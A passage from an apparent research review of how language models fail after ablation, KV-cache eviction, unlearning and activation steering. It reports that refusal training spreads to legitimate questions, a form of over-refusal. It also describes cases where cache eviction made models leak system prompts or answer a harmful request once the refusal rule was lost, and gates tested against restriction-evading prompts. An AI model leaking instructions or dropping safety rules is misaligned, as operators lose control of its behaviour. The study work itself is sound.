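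The choice of replacement entries also matters. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) overwrote the prompt's entries in the upper layers of four models and kept the original entries in the lower layers. One version used zeros, and another used entries from a prompt with the same chat format but with the letter "a" repeated in place of the user's message.

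Without any edit, Qwen3-4B answered 90% of school arithmetic problems correctly. When the researchers overwrote layer 30 and everything above it, accuracy was 88% with the filler and 48% with zeros. When they started at layer 27, accuracy with zeros fell to 1%. In one example from that setting, the model had to find the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount. With zeros, it began a sentence and then repeated "dog". With the filler, it took 10% off instead of 30% and answered $90 in ordinary sentences.

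Both edits remove the same entries, but one produces visibly broken text, while the other produces a mistake that readers would catch only by checking the sum. The ablation experiments show a similar difference between zero ablation and gentler replacements. The filler is a normal cache for a message with no content, so the model can continue as usual with less information.

When the cache held entries from a different request, the model fluently answered the wrong question, as Li and Janson's idea of spoofing would suggest. In one case the researchers asked for code to sort points by distance from the origin, and overwrote the cache with entries from a request to sort colours by brightness. The model wrote a sorting function with the right name, but it compared brightness. When the entries came from a request about prime numbers, the function again had the right name but searched for primes.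 The code looked normal at a glance, but running it on test cases exposed both errors.

A loop can also contain sensible text. When Zhou and colleagues masked outdated facts in the long numbered lists, Qwen3.8-27B lost 43 answers that it had previously completed. In 37 of these it reached the length limit, usually while looking up the same facts repeatedly. It had already mentioned the right answer in 27 of the 37. A reader would see that the model hadn't settled on an answer, which is more useful than seeing a confident wrong one.

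### Losing some instructions and not others

Eviction to save memory doesn't target any particular fact, so neither the developer nor the user knows what has been lost. In *No Token Left Behind*, an early paper on the consequences, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) discarded half the cache with H2O, a widely used method that keeps the tokens that have received the most attention. In one example, the model could no longer recall which book a passage was about but still gave its publication year. In another, it named a conversation topic that had never come up. Llama-2-7B also answered a harmful request after losing part of the system prompt that told it to refuse.

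One experiment measured the loss from discarding less important cache entries by having the model look up values by key in a list of random strings. Accuracy was 43.2% with half the cache kept, 10.6% with a quarter and 4.0% with a fifth. Storing those entries at low precision (four bits per number) instead of discarding them returned accuracy to 100%, so the model needed only a rough version of them. The accuracy figures don't show what kind of wrong answer the model gave when the entries were missing.

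Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* that eviction weakens some instructions more than others. They tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in a certain language. As they discarded more of the cache, the models soon ignored some requirements but continued to follow others. The differences were larger when a prompt contained several requirements, which suggests that the instructions were competing for space in the cache.

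In the paper's main case study, the system prompt began with a rule against revealing its instructions, followed by a task. With moderate eviction, the model still did the task well but revealed the instructions when a user simply asked for them. Several eviction methods had kept most of the cache entries for the task but discarded more of those for the secrecy rule. When Chen and colleagues put the task before the rule, performance on the task dropped quickly instead. At very high eviction, the leaks decreased again because the model no longer had the text to reveal.

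A model that has lost an instruction in this way produces normal text and may complete the rest of its task correctly. Testing only the task would reveal little wrong, and a user who has never seen the system prompt can't know that a rule is missing. Chen and colleagues reduced the leaks by making the eviction methods discard a similar share of each instruction, or by protecting chosen words. Equal shares alone weren't enough. K-Norm, one of the five methods, already discarded almost equal shares of the two instructions, but it discarded the wrong words within each, and the model leaked more and followed instructions less well.

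## Unlearning experiments

Ablating a head or deleting a cache entry removes information, and the rest of the network produces an output without it. Unlearning usually involves further training, so the developer also chooses a training objective. Depending mainly on that objective, models trained to forget the same facts have repeated one word, said they weren't sure, or named a different person.

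### One question under several objectives

Most of these experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, a model can know about them only from fine-tuning. Researchers then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest.

In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made copies of Llama-2-Chat-7B forget 20 authors, using a different objective for each copy. They then asked each copy to name the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, who is Nikolai Abilov in the benchmark.

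| Objective | Reply |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | "full full full", or "running" over and over |
| Negative preference optimization | Yevgeny Grishin, with rambling or repeated claims about his work and prizes |
| Maximum entropy | Nikolai Abkov, a writer of alternate history |
| Training on refusals | "I'm not sure." |
| Training to prefer refusals to the true answer | "I'm not sure about that topic." |
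| Attention smoothing | Yevgeny Grinch |

Negative preference optimization and attention smoothing work quite differently but led to nearly the same wrong name. The original model may already have ranked a name beginning "Yevgeny Gri" highly, as the next-best-guess claim would predict. The paper doesn't give that ranking, so this explanation is a guess.

The maximum-entropy model's coherent reply to this one question is not typical of that method. The researchers measured how varied the words in each reply were, on a scale where 100% means no repetition. For this set of authors, the average was 0% to 2.5% for gradient ascent, about 15% for maximum entropy, about 50% for negative preference optimization, nearly 80% for attention smoothing and 98% for training on refusals.

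### Objectives that only push the answer down

Gradient ascent minimises

L = average of (1/T) × log p(y | x)

where x is a question, y is its true answer and T is the number of tokens in that answer. A logarithm has no lower limit, so training can always reduce this loss further. A model that gives the true answer a probability of one in a million can still improve by making it one in a billion. The formula doesn't mention any other answer. Researchers usually add a second term that trains the model on material it should keep, and the gradient ascent models in the table had one. That term helps protect the other authors, but it doesn't specify a reply about the forgotten ones.

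Given the squeezing effect described earlier, we would expect the model to give a single substitute answer with very high confidence. A single word did take over, but that word was "running", which is very unlikely to have been the second most likely answer to a question about a person. The updates to shared weights had evidently damaged much more than one fact.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely:

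L = average of (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here r is the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original, and β is a constant. The push is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent. This factor equals 1 at the start and approaches 0 as r shrinks, but it falls slowly. At the common setting of β = 0.1, it is still two-thirds after the probability has fallen a thousandfold.

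In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) isolated the effect of the objective by changing only the forgetting loss in their own training procedure. With their own loss, the model recited none of the Harry Potter passages it was meant to forget and scored 0.658 on questions about material it should keep. With gradient ascent, it scored only 0.060 on those questions. With NPO, it scored 0.662 but still recited the Harry Potter passages almost word for word. The researchers trained only once with each objective and had designed the rest of the procedure around their own loss, so the other objectives might do better in a different procedure.

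### Scrambling the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a layer in the middle of the network instead of on the answer:

L = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

where h(x) is the layer's activation on text to forget, u is a random direction fixed in advance and c is a large constant. A second term keeps activations on other text close to their original values. RMU resembles ablation with a constant, except that the constant is meant to disrupt later layers. Nothing in the loss determines what those layers then produce.

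Researchers often test RMU with multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Zare Zade and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B's accuracy on dangerous biology fell from 64.3% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Like the multiple-choice tests described earlier, these tests don't show what the model would have written.

The sample replies in *BLADE* vary. Asked who was arrested for the murders in a Harry Potter book, an RMU model substituted "Dobby", a house-elf in the same series, for the right answer, Frank Bryce. Asked about an alternative ending to *The Hunger Games*, another RMU model replied "rock music." In TOFU, a third RMU model gave the answer it was supposed to have forgotten.

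### Targets built from generic predictions

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich took a different approach in *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), giving the model something specific to predict instead of the forgotten text. They wanted it to continue a sentence about Harry as if it had never read the books. First they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it favoured wizards and Hogwarts even more strongly. They then compared the logits of this reinforced copy with those of the original:

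v(generic) = v(original) − α × ReLU(v(reinforced) − v(original))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α sets the strength. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a logit of 8 as the name of Harry's best friend and "Tom" a logit of 5, and the extra training raises "Ron" to 10 and leaves "Tom" at 5. With α = 2, the new targets are 4 for "Ron" and 5 for "Tom". Eldan and Russinovich also replaced names and terms from the books with ordinary ones when they generated the targets. They then fine-tuned the original model on these targets.

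This target lowers only the tokens that the books promote, so it builds in a version of the next-best-guess claim. A plausible substitute is the intended result here.

Later work questioned how much the fine-tuning had achieved. A 2024 study by Thaker and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt could match fine-tuning on generated answers. A later section describes an automated audit of the Harry Potter model. Other researchers kept the idea of favouring likely alternatives. ULD trains a small assistant model on the material to be forgotten and subtracts its logits from the main model's. The inverted hinge loss lowers the probability of the correct token and raises that of a likely alternative.

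*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested ULD and the inverted hinge loss on TOFU. The token to be forgotten was still among the model's five most likely predictions 53% of the time after ULD and 38% of the time after the inverted hinge loss. In many cases, then, the wrong answer may have only narrowly overtaken the correct one. When asked where the author Evelyn Desmet was born, the ULD model output London instead of Brussels.

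### What TOFU measures

TOFU's main test compares the unlearned model with a reference model that researchers fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. For each question about the forgotten authors, the test computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer. It then checks whether the two models' ratios could come from the same distribution. TOFU calls the resulting p-value forget quality and treats the models as indistinguishable if it is above 0.05.

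Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, also use three scores that run from 0 to 1, where higher is better:

- The memorization score rises as the model forgets. It combines how easily and how exactly the model reproduces the true answer, how probable a paraphrase of it is, and how strongly the model prefers that paraphrase to wrong answers.
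- The utility score measures answers about the remaining fictional authors, real authors and facts about the world.
- The gibberish score comes from a classifier that judges how likely the replies to forgotten questions are to be clean text.

The scores are harmonic or simple averages, and none counts plausible wrong answers, so a model that invents a birthplace can score as well as one that answers vaguely. Turani and colleagues call a model collapsed if its utility is less than half its original value or its gibberish score is below 0.50.

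### GUARD-IT

GUARD-IT, the method in this paper, steers the model's activations only for questions close to the forgotten material and doesn't change its weights.

To prepare it, the researchers sort the texts to forget into clusters by topic. They run each text through the model and store the average activation of each cluster at one early layer. They also store an average for the texts to keep. When a question arrives, a separate small model compares it with the centre of each cluster. If no similarity reaches 0.55, the main model runs as usual. Otherwise the program averages the vectors of the matching clusters and removes the part that they share with the texts to keep. It then subtracts what remains from the activation h:

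h′ = (h − αv) × ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

where v is the resulting vector, scaled to the length of a typical activation, and α is 0.2 or 0.3 for the Llama models. The last factor restores h to its original length, so the intervention changes only its direction.

Turani and colleagues compared GUARD-IT with 16 other methods in their main TOFU tests. The table shows some results for Llama-3.2-1B after unlearning meant to make it forget ten authors. Before unlearning, its memorization score was 0.09 and its utility was 0.60.

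| Method | Memorization score (higher means more forgotten) | Utility | Gibberish score (higher means cleaner text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model that never saw the authors | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| RMU | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Training to prefer refusals | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Instruction to refuse, with GUARD-IT's gate | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

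Gradient ascent has the highest memorization score (0.99, where higher means less memorization) because the broken model can't reproduce anything. This overshoots the goal, since the reference model scores only 0.65. With ten authors to forget, gradient ascent, PDU and CEU all ended with a utility of zero in all three sizes of Llama. Training to prefer refusals also collapsed in the smallest model, but its replies were clean text.

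The results depend on the amount of material to be forgotten as well as the objective. When the task was to forget only two authors, gradient ascent preserved utility and produced mostly clean text, but it removed less of the material, with memorization scores of 0.37 to 0.45.

GUARD-IT scored at least 0.53 for memorization and 0.80 for clean text in all six combinations of Llama model and number of authors. No other method met both thresholds and preserved utility in all six. UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after adjusting the logits, had a better overall score than GUARD-IT in the two larger models with ten authors, but barely forgot anything in the 3B model with two. GUARD-IT passed the forget quality test with two authors (p-values of 0.77 and 0.92 for the two models tested) but failed it with ten.

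Turani and colleagues attribute the fluent replies to the preserved length of the activations, but the direction of the change evidently matters too. When they replaced the clusters with one vector and applied it to every question, the 1B model's gibberish score fell to 0.40 with two authors and 0.13 with ten.

### Plausible wrong answers from GUARD-IT

The paper includes the replies of three model sizes to three questions about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an author the models were meant to forget. In the benchmark, his father is a florist and his mother a game developer. One question was how their jobs had influenced him. The 3B model gave his father's job as chef and his mother's as florist. The 1B model gave only the claim that their jobs had played a significant role in his view of the world. The 8B model gave the right answer, which counts as stale here because it should have been forgotten.

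The models were asked whether the writer had written any books besides two named in the question. The 1B model wrongly said no, and the 3B model invented a title, *Le Jour de Rêve*. The 8B model replied that he was known for work in "the Paganism genre". In all, six of the nine replies are fluent but wrong or irrelevant, two are vague and one is correct.

Turani and colleagues think the model gives substitutes because steering suppresses the memorized detail but not the author or the relation in the question. The circuit studies suggest a similar explanation. After steering, the model also assigned "florist" to the mother instead of the father, which suggests that part of the original fact survived. These few selected examples don't show how often each outcome occurs, and Turani and colleagues don't report where "chef" ranked before steering.

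The intervention does not affect other replies. On the ten-author task, the gate switched on for 86% of questions about forgotten authors, and for 74% when the researchers put the questions inside prompts designed to get around restrictions. The unmodified model answers the rest and can give stale answers. The facts are still in the weights, so anyone who can remove the stored vectors can recover the original model.

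### An instruction to refuse

For the last row of the table, Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse and not to guess. The memorization score was 0.14, close to its original 0.09. The score depends on the probability that the model gives to the forgotten answer. The instruction barely changed that probability, so by this measure the refusal hides the answer without removing it.

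The result may be weaker evidence about successful refusals than it appears, because the 1B model probably ignored the instruction much of the time. The paper reports that word overlap between the control's output and the forgotten answer was 0.80 with two authors and 0.72 with ten, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 before the intervention. A brief refusal would share few words with the answer, and the gate misses too few questions to explain such high overlap.

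Zare Zade and colleagues provide better evidence from a model that did learn to refuse. They trained Llama-2-Chat-7B to decline questions about 20 authors while preserving its answers about others. Its replies about the 20 then shared only 4% of their words with the true answers. But when given the true answer one token at a time, the model still typically gave each next token a 69% probability.

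### Deliberate uncertainty in BLADE

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues designed BLADE to make the model uncertain instead of confidently wrong. Its forgetting loss is

L = average over tokens of max(0, τ × log V − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, V is the size of the vocabulary, and τ is a target between 0 and 1. Maximum-entropy methods push every prediction towards an even spread over the whole vocabulary. BLADE stops pushing once a token reaches the target. Before each forgetting step, it also repairs damage to the material the model should keep, and it increases the weight on that material whenever performance there slips.

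Even at a moderate target of τ = 0.5, a model with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have to be as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among about 358 tokens. The loss applies to every token in the forgotten text, including words such as "is" and "the", which helps explain why the model can lose its grammar along with the fact.

In a test that required Llama-3.2-1B to forget 20 authors, BLADE reduced the probability of the true answers to 0.009, compared with 0.116 in the reference model. Utility was about 0.59 in both. Replies to questions about forgotten material were sometimes nonsensical. Asked for one author's gender, the model produced a string beginning "yourselvesilden". Asked who was arrested in the Harry Potter story, it output "197".

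Toufikuzzaman and colleagues defend meaningless output after unlearning because it makes it obvious that the knowledge is missing, whereas a believable wrong answer about private, copyrighted or hazardous material can mislead people. They add that a developer could easily convert meaningless output into "I don't know".

The argument works for "yourselvesilden", but "197" looks broken only because the question asked for a person. If the question had asked for a number, "197" would be a substitute answer. Converting broken output into a refusal would also require software that can tell it from a substitute answer. The paper's examples don't show how many of BLADE's failures would be obvious to a reader.

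### Attention smoothing and attention shifting

Zare Zade and colleagues object to gibberish for another reason. It reveals that someone has applied unlearning, and they argue that the forgotten information may still be recoverable. Their method, attention smoothing, aims to remove facts while keeping the text fluent. It starts with a copy of the model in which every attention head computes

softmax(QKᵀ / (τ√d)) V

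where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The normal setting is τ = 1, and a higher value spreads attention more evenly over earlier tokens. The researchers then train the original model to match the copy's predictions on the texts to forget.

The method relies on the fact that a model has to attend to a few specific tokens to produce an author's name, while "is" or "the" depends less on any one token. As τ rose, the model's loss increased much faster on factual words than on grammatical ones. The researchers used a τ of 2.3 for TOFU, and values above 4 almost always produced gibberish. They also prove that a suitable value exists, but the proof assumes that facts disappear at a lower τ than the one at which grammar starts to fail, so the measurements matter more. Smoothing only layers 6 to 8 worked almost as well, which fits Geva and colleagues'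 finding that early layers gather facts about a subject.

The smoothed copy can no longer retrieve the exact name but can still write a sentence about an author, so a model trained to imitate it does the same. The fabricated name "Yevgeny Grinch" is therefore a successful result by this standard.

Tan and colleagues wanted to avoid fabrication. Their method, attention shifting, first finds the important tokens in the text to forget by masking each one and measuring how much the model's uncertainty changes. It then reduces attention to those tokens:

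a′(j) = a(j) × (1 − λm(j)) / Σ a(k) × (1 − λm(k))

where a(j) is the original attention to token j, m(j) is 1 for important tokens and 0 for others, and λ sets the strength of the reduction. The other tokens receive the lost attention, much as they do after masking in a key-value cache. A small set of added weights learns to reproduce this pattern, and a second term strengthens attention to important tokens in the material to keep. No part of the loss rewards a substitute answer.

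This model answered "Nobody knows" when asked where Evelyn Desmet was born. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with the original facts and detected no reproduced or fabricated facts. Rewording the questions or adding noise to them raised the fabrication rate to between 5% and 7%.

The grader counted a reply as fabricated only if it was coherent and factually wrong, so the zero doesn't include garbled text. At least one of the paper's examples, about another author's date of birth, starts normally and then becomes garbled. "Nobody knows" is also a claim about the world, and it is false in the benchmark, so "I don't know" would be more accurate.

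### Should the model guess or refuse?

Unlearning methods differ in their criteria for success. Under one standard, the model should behave as if it had never seen the material, including any wrong guesses it would then make. Under the other, it should make it obvious that the knowledge is missing.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend the first standard. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that satisfy

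Dist(unlearned model, model retrained without F) ≤ τ

where F is a precisely specified set of training data, Dist measures how far apart the two models are, and τ is the permitted difference. Refusal, suppression and replacement in the style of Eldan and Russinovich may be useful, but Yoon and colleagues regard them as different goals that need different names and tests.

The main reason given for comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the specified data is that the retrained model provides a definite target. An instruction to forget that Paris is the capital of France doesn't specify whether the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Under the retraining standard, the model should say whatever it would have said if it had been trained without that data.

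They also point out that training data can teach skills as well as facts. Suppose a company trains a model on someone's worked mathematical solutions without permission. After a request to delete them, the model might refuse every question in that dataset while still using the reasoning skills it learned from them. The model would pass a test that counts refusals, but comparing it with a model retrained without the solutions could show that the skill remained.

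Tan and colleagues reply that this standard gives poor results where wrong answers do harm, as in medicine or law. In those fields, they prefer a refusal, a minimal reply or silence. In their own results, the ULD model that wrongly gave London as Desmet's birthplace scored better on forget quality (0.89) than the attention-shifting model that answered "Nobody knows" (0.17).

Yoon and colleagues could accept this and still object to the word "unlearning". In their view, a developer who wants refusals should measure refusals, but shouldn't present them as evidence that the influence of the data is gone. They also warn that a lower match with the true answer isn't always better. In the BLADE experiments, the reference model's replies had a word overlap of about 0.4 with the true answers, although it was never trained on them. BLADE reduced the overlap to about 0.04, which is too low by the retraining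 standard, yet it got a better combined score than the reference.

Overshooting can also expose what someone wanted to remove. Before GUARD-IT, an attacker could almost perfectly identify the texts to be forgotten because the model assigned them unusually high probability. Afterwards, the model assigned them lower probability than text it had never seen, so an attacker can reverse the test and still identify them with an AUC of about 0.75. A distinctive refusal could likewise reveal that someone had asked for a particular person's data to be deleted.

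Refusal training also has a practical drawback, because refusals tend to spread to questions the model should still answer. Zare Zade and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B to decline questions about a group of real people. On questions about other people, the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 78% to under 3%. A version that explicitly protected those other answers kept the overlap at 71%.

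The retraining standard allows a model to decline to answer instead of guessing wrongly. A model that had learned to recognise gaps in its knowledge would still decline after retraining, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions about many unfamiliar names. TOFU's reference model probably guesses because its fine-tuning contained only answered questions. The standard therefore preserves whatever habits the original training produced, and those habits determine whether a user sees a warning or a substitute answer.

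Developers may be able to both remove the fact and add a refusal. Zare Zade and colleagues combined attention smoothing with refusal training on the 20-author task. Compared with refusal training alone, the combination raised their forgetting score, which includes the probability of the true answer, from 61 to 87 out of 100, and raised utility from 74 to 76. A developer who removed the fact first and then added the refusal could compare the model with a retrained one after the first step and check its refusals after the second.

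## Activation steering experiments

Activation steering usually adds a signal to a model, such as a push towards cheerfulness or honesty, whereas ablation, cache eviction and unlearning remove something. A wrong answer from a steered model could therefore be the answer that was second most likely before steering, or it could come from the added signal.

### Building and scaling a steering vector

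As in the earlier cheerfulness example, researchers usually build a steering vector from texts that do and don't show the behaviour they want. With paired texts, they average the differences in activations at one layer:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺(n) − h⁻(n))

where N is the number of pairs, and h⁺(n) and h⁻(n) are the activations for the two texts in pair n. The program then replaces each activation h at that layer with

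h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, built each steering vector for Llama-3-8B from 50 pairs of opposite answers to the same multiple-choice question, with a different question for each pair. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that each vector increased, and asked another language model which of these were relevant to the intended behaviour. On average, about 104 features were irrelevant and fewer than 8 were relevant. With so many irrelevant features in a vector, steering could easily disturb a fact by accident.

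An α of 5 doesn't by itself show how strong an intervention is, because the lengths of vectors and activations vary between models and layers. Later layers rescale their input before using it, so the effect depends mainly on how far the added vector turns the activation. A perpendicular vector a tenth as long as the activation turns it by about 6 degrees, and one of equal length turns it by 45 degrees.

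Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, therefore scaled v to length 1 and multiplied it by the typical length of an activation at that layer, so that α gives the steering strength as a fraction of that length. For each behaviour, they looked for the widest range of strengths at which every sampled reply stayed clean. A reply counted as clean if its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20% and it did not repeat itself too much.

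| Model | Steered layer | Largest clean strength, depending on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 of 34 | 0.8% to 6% of the typical activation length |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 of 48 | 2% to 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 of 28 | 30% to 80% |

A vector half as long as a typical activation would be acceptable for some behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B but far too strong for any of them in the two Gemma models. The number of steered tokens also matters. Ong and colleagues added the vector at every token, whereas Kazei added vectors only once, just before the reply, and got readable answers from Qwen3-1.7B even with vectors about as long as a typical activation.

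### What theory predicts as strength increases

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how next-token probabilities should respond to α. They used a simplified model in which the steered activation feeds directly into the logits. There, the steered probability of token z is proportional to

p(z) × exp(α × M(z))

where p(z) is its original probability. M(z) is the token's average log-probability after texts that show the concept, minus its average after the comparison texts. This is the earlier formula for changes in several logits at once, with each change proportional to M(z).

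Suppose a developer takes the hypothetical model in the softmax example and steers it towards the concept of the sea as it completes "The capital of France is". Let M be 2 for Marseille, which is a port, 5 for "sea" and 0 for every other token. Before steering, "sea" has a probability of one in a million.

| Strength α | Paris | Lyon | Marseille | "sea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
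| 1 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Under greedy decoding, the answer is "Paris" until α reaches about 1.7, "Marseille" from there to about 3.4, and "sea" above that. If the program adds the same vector at every step, the model may keep producing "sea", so that the reply becomes "sea sea sea".

Marseille's probability rises and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this pattern a bump and prove that most tokens' probabilities follow it in the simplified model. The probabilities of tokens with the highest M keep rising. They also prove that the model's average loss increases in proportion to α² when α is small, so halving a weak push cuts the increase to about a quarter.

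A full transformer has many more layers but behaves just as simply at the extreme. As α grows without limit, the logits approach those the steering vector would produce by itself, so the output stops depending on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters and found both the bumps and the eventual dominance of a few tokens.

### Where the text starts to break

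Experiments show the same progression, though different papers measure steering strength in different units. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered models towards explaining things by analogy. At strengths of 0.5 to 1.0, the word "imagine" appeared one to three times in a reply, up from none. At 2.0, it appeared 37 to 40 times in Gemma's replies but only 4 times in Llama's, and quality scores fell to between 1.0 and 1.4 out of 5.

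Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures. As they increased the steering strength, the intended behaviour became more pronounced, peaked and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. At the best strength, the replies had therefore already lost some quality. Vectors built from more examples tolerated stronger steering.

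The choice of layer can matter as much as the steering strength. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to be dismissive, then steered it back towards compassion. Adding a fixed vector worked best at layer 29 of 80, and high strengths severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30. The direction of steering also matters. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence collapsed earlier and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one.

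### Scoring accuracy and fluency separately

A study can detect fluent errors only if it measures correctness and text quality separately, preferably on the same replies. Wang and colleagues did this when they steered Llama-3-8B towards hallucination. They had a language model judge whether each of 50 replies contained a hallucination, and they measured fluency with a separate score that falls when text becomes repetitive.

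| Vector | Replies judged to hallucinate | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 7.65 |
| Average difference | 10% | 7.30 |
| Same vector with irrelevant features removed and relevant ones added | 18% | 7.34 |

Hallucinated replies rose from one to nine, while the text became only slightly more repetitive. The researchers had set the average-difference vector to the largest strength that didn't harm the text, so the experiment shows that steering can cause fluent errors but not how common they are at other strengths.

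*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest sign that steering can accidentally damage factual accuracy. The steering was meant to make models judge an argument by its logical form instead of by how plausible its content sounds. Perplexity barely changed at the best steering strengths, about 0.4 to 0.6, but clearly worsened from 0.8. Accuracy on tasks that need factual knowledge fell sharply as steering suppressed content, while accuracy on formal logic often held up better. The paper reports perplexity and task accuracy separately, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers were fluent.

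Herbster and colleagues have a similar gap in their evidence, because they measured coherence on different prompts from those in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Coherence stayed at about 87 to 89 out of 100 under honesty steering, but adding a fixed vector at the settings they chose lowered scores on all three of their capability benchmarks, including MMLU.

They also tested two methods that change a token's activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. One of these preserved capabilities best. The other still reduced Llama's capabilities under honesty steering, because the activations for ordinary questions lay close to the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the method changed them even though the text contained nothing dishonest.

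In Qwen2.5-7B, *Steering at the Source* found the opposite mismatch. MMLU scores hardly changed even though strong steering damaged the text.

Some coherence scores are designed not to penalize factual errors. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reproduces the instructions given to a language model that grades steered replies. A score of 100 is supposed to mean that a reply contains no hallucinations, but the instructions also tell the grader to ignore correctness and that a completely incorrect answer could still get 100. A researcher who uses this score to choose a steering strength will rule out strengths that produce incoherent text, but not those that produce fluent false statements such as "Alfred Russel Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*."

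### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues made the broadest measurement of what else changes when someone steers a model. They built a vector for each of 67 behaviours, ranging from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests. They kept the vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

They applied each vector at five strengths within its clean range and generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at every strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, then rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of the ratings against steering strength gave the size and direction of each effect.

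Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median size of these significant effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths. In a small control experiment, random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points. About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which vectors tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse.

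The side effects of steering one behaviour on another often weren't mutual. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where both effects were significant, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. Because the similarity between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, it can't fully predict these side effects.

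To forecast side effects before steering, Ong and colleagues trained two simple tools on unsteered text. One is a linear map W that estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later. The other is a probe r(j) that estimates the rating for behaviour j from the later activations. The predicted effect of vector v(i) on behaviour j is the dot product

⟨W v(i), r(j)⟩

In the 10% of cases where it predicted the largest effects, the new method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Plain similarity between vectors got the direction right 66% to 75% of the time in its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in any of the three models. The new method was better at ranking a vector's side effects, with average correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 between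 predicted and measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for similarity.

Factual accuracy is not one of the 67 behaviours. The closest ones include naming sources, disclosing uncertainty, correcting a false premise and keeping to a supplied document. A reply that attributed a claim to an invented study could get a high rating for naming its source. A developer might therefore learn from the forecasts that steering will make the model hedge less, but not that it will make the model name the wrong author. The check for clean text wouldn't catch that error either, because a fluent wrong answer can pass both the perplexity and the repetition test.

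The method could extend to factual accuracy, since it needs a probe for the affected behaviour but not a steering vector for it. Training that probe would require replies to questions with known answers. The probe would also have to detect rare errors about particular facts, which may be harder to identify from activations than a general habit such as terseness.

### Error scores that misread broken text

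*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) studies five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. Zolfaghari trained one version of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. A simple classifier could tell the two versions' activations apart almost perfectly. Zolfaghari then computed the average difference between the activations and added it to the version trained on correct answers, to test whether this would make it answer wrongly.

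An automatic scorer compared the embedding of each reply, a vector that represents the text's meaning, with the embeddings of a correct and an incorrect reference answer. It counted a reply as wrong if the reply's embedding was more similar to that of the incorrect answer. The table shows the share of 60 replies that it counted as wrong. A strength of 1 means that the added vector was as long as the model's average activation.

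| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% |
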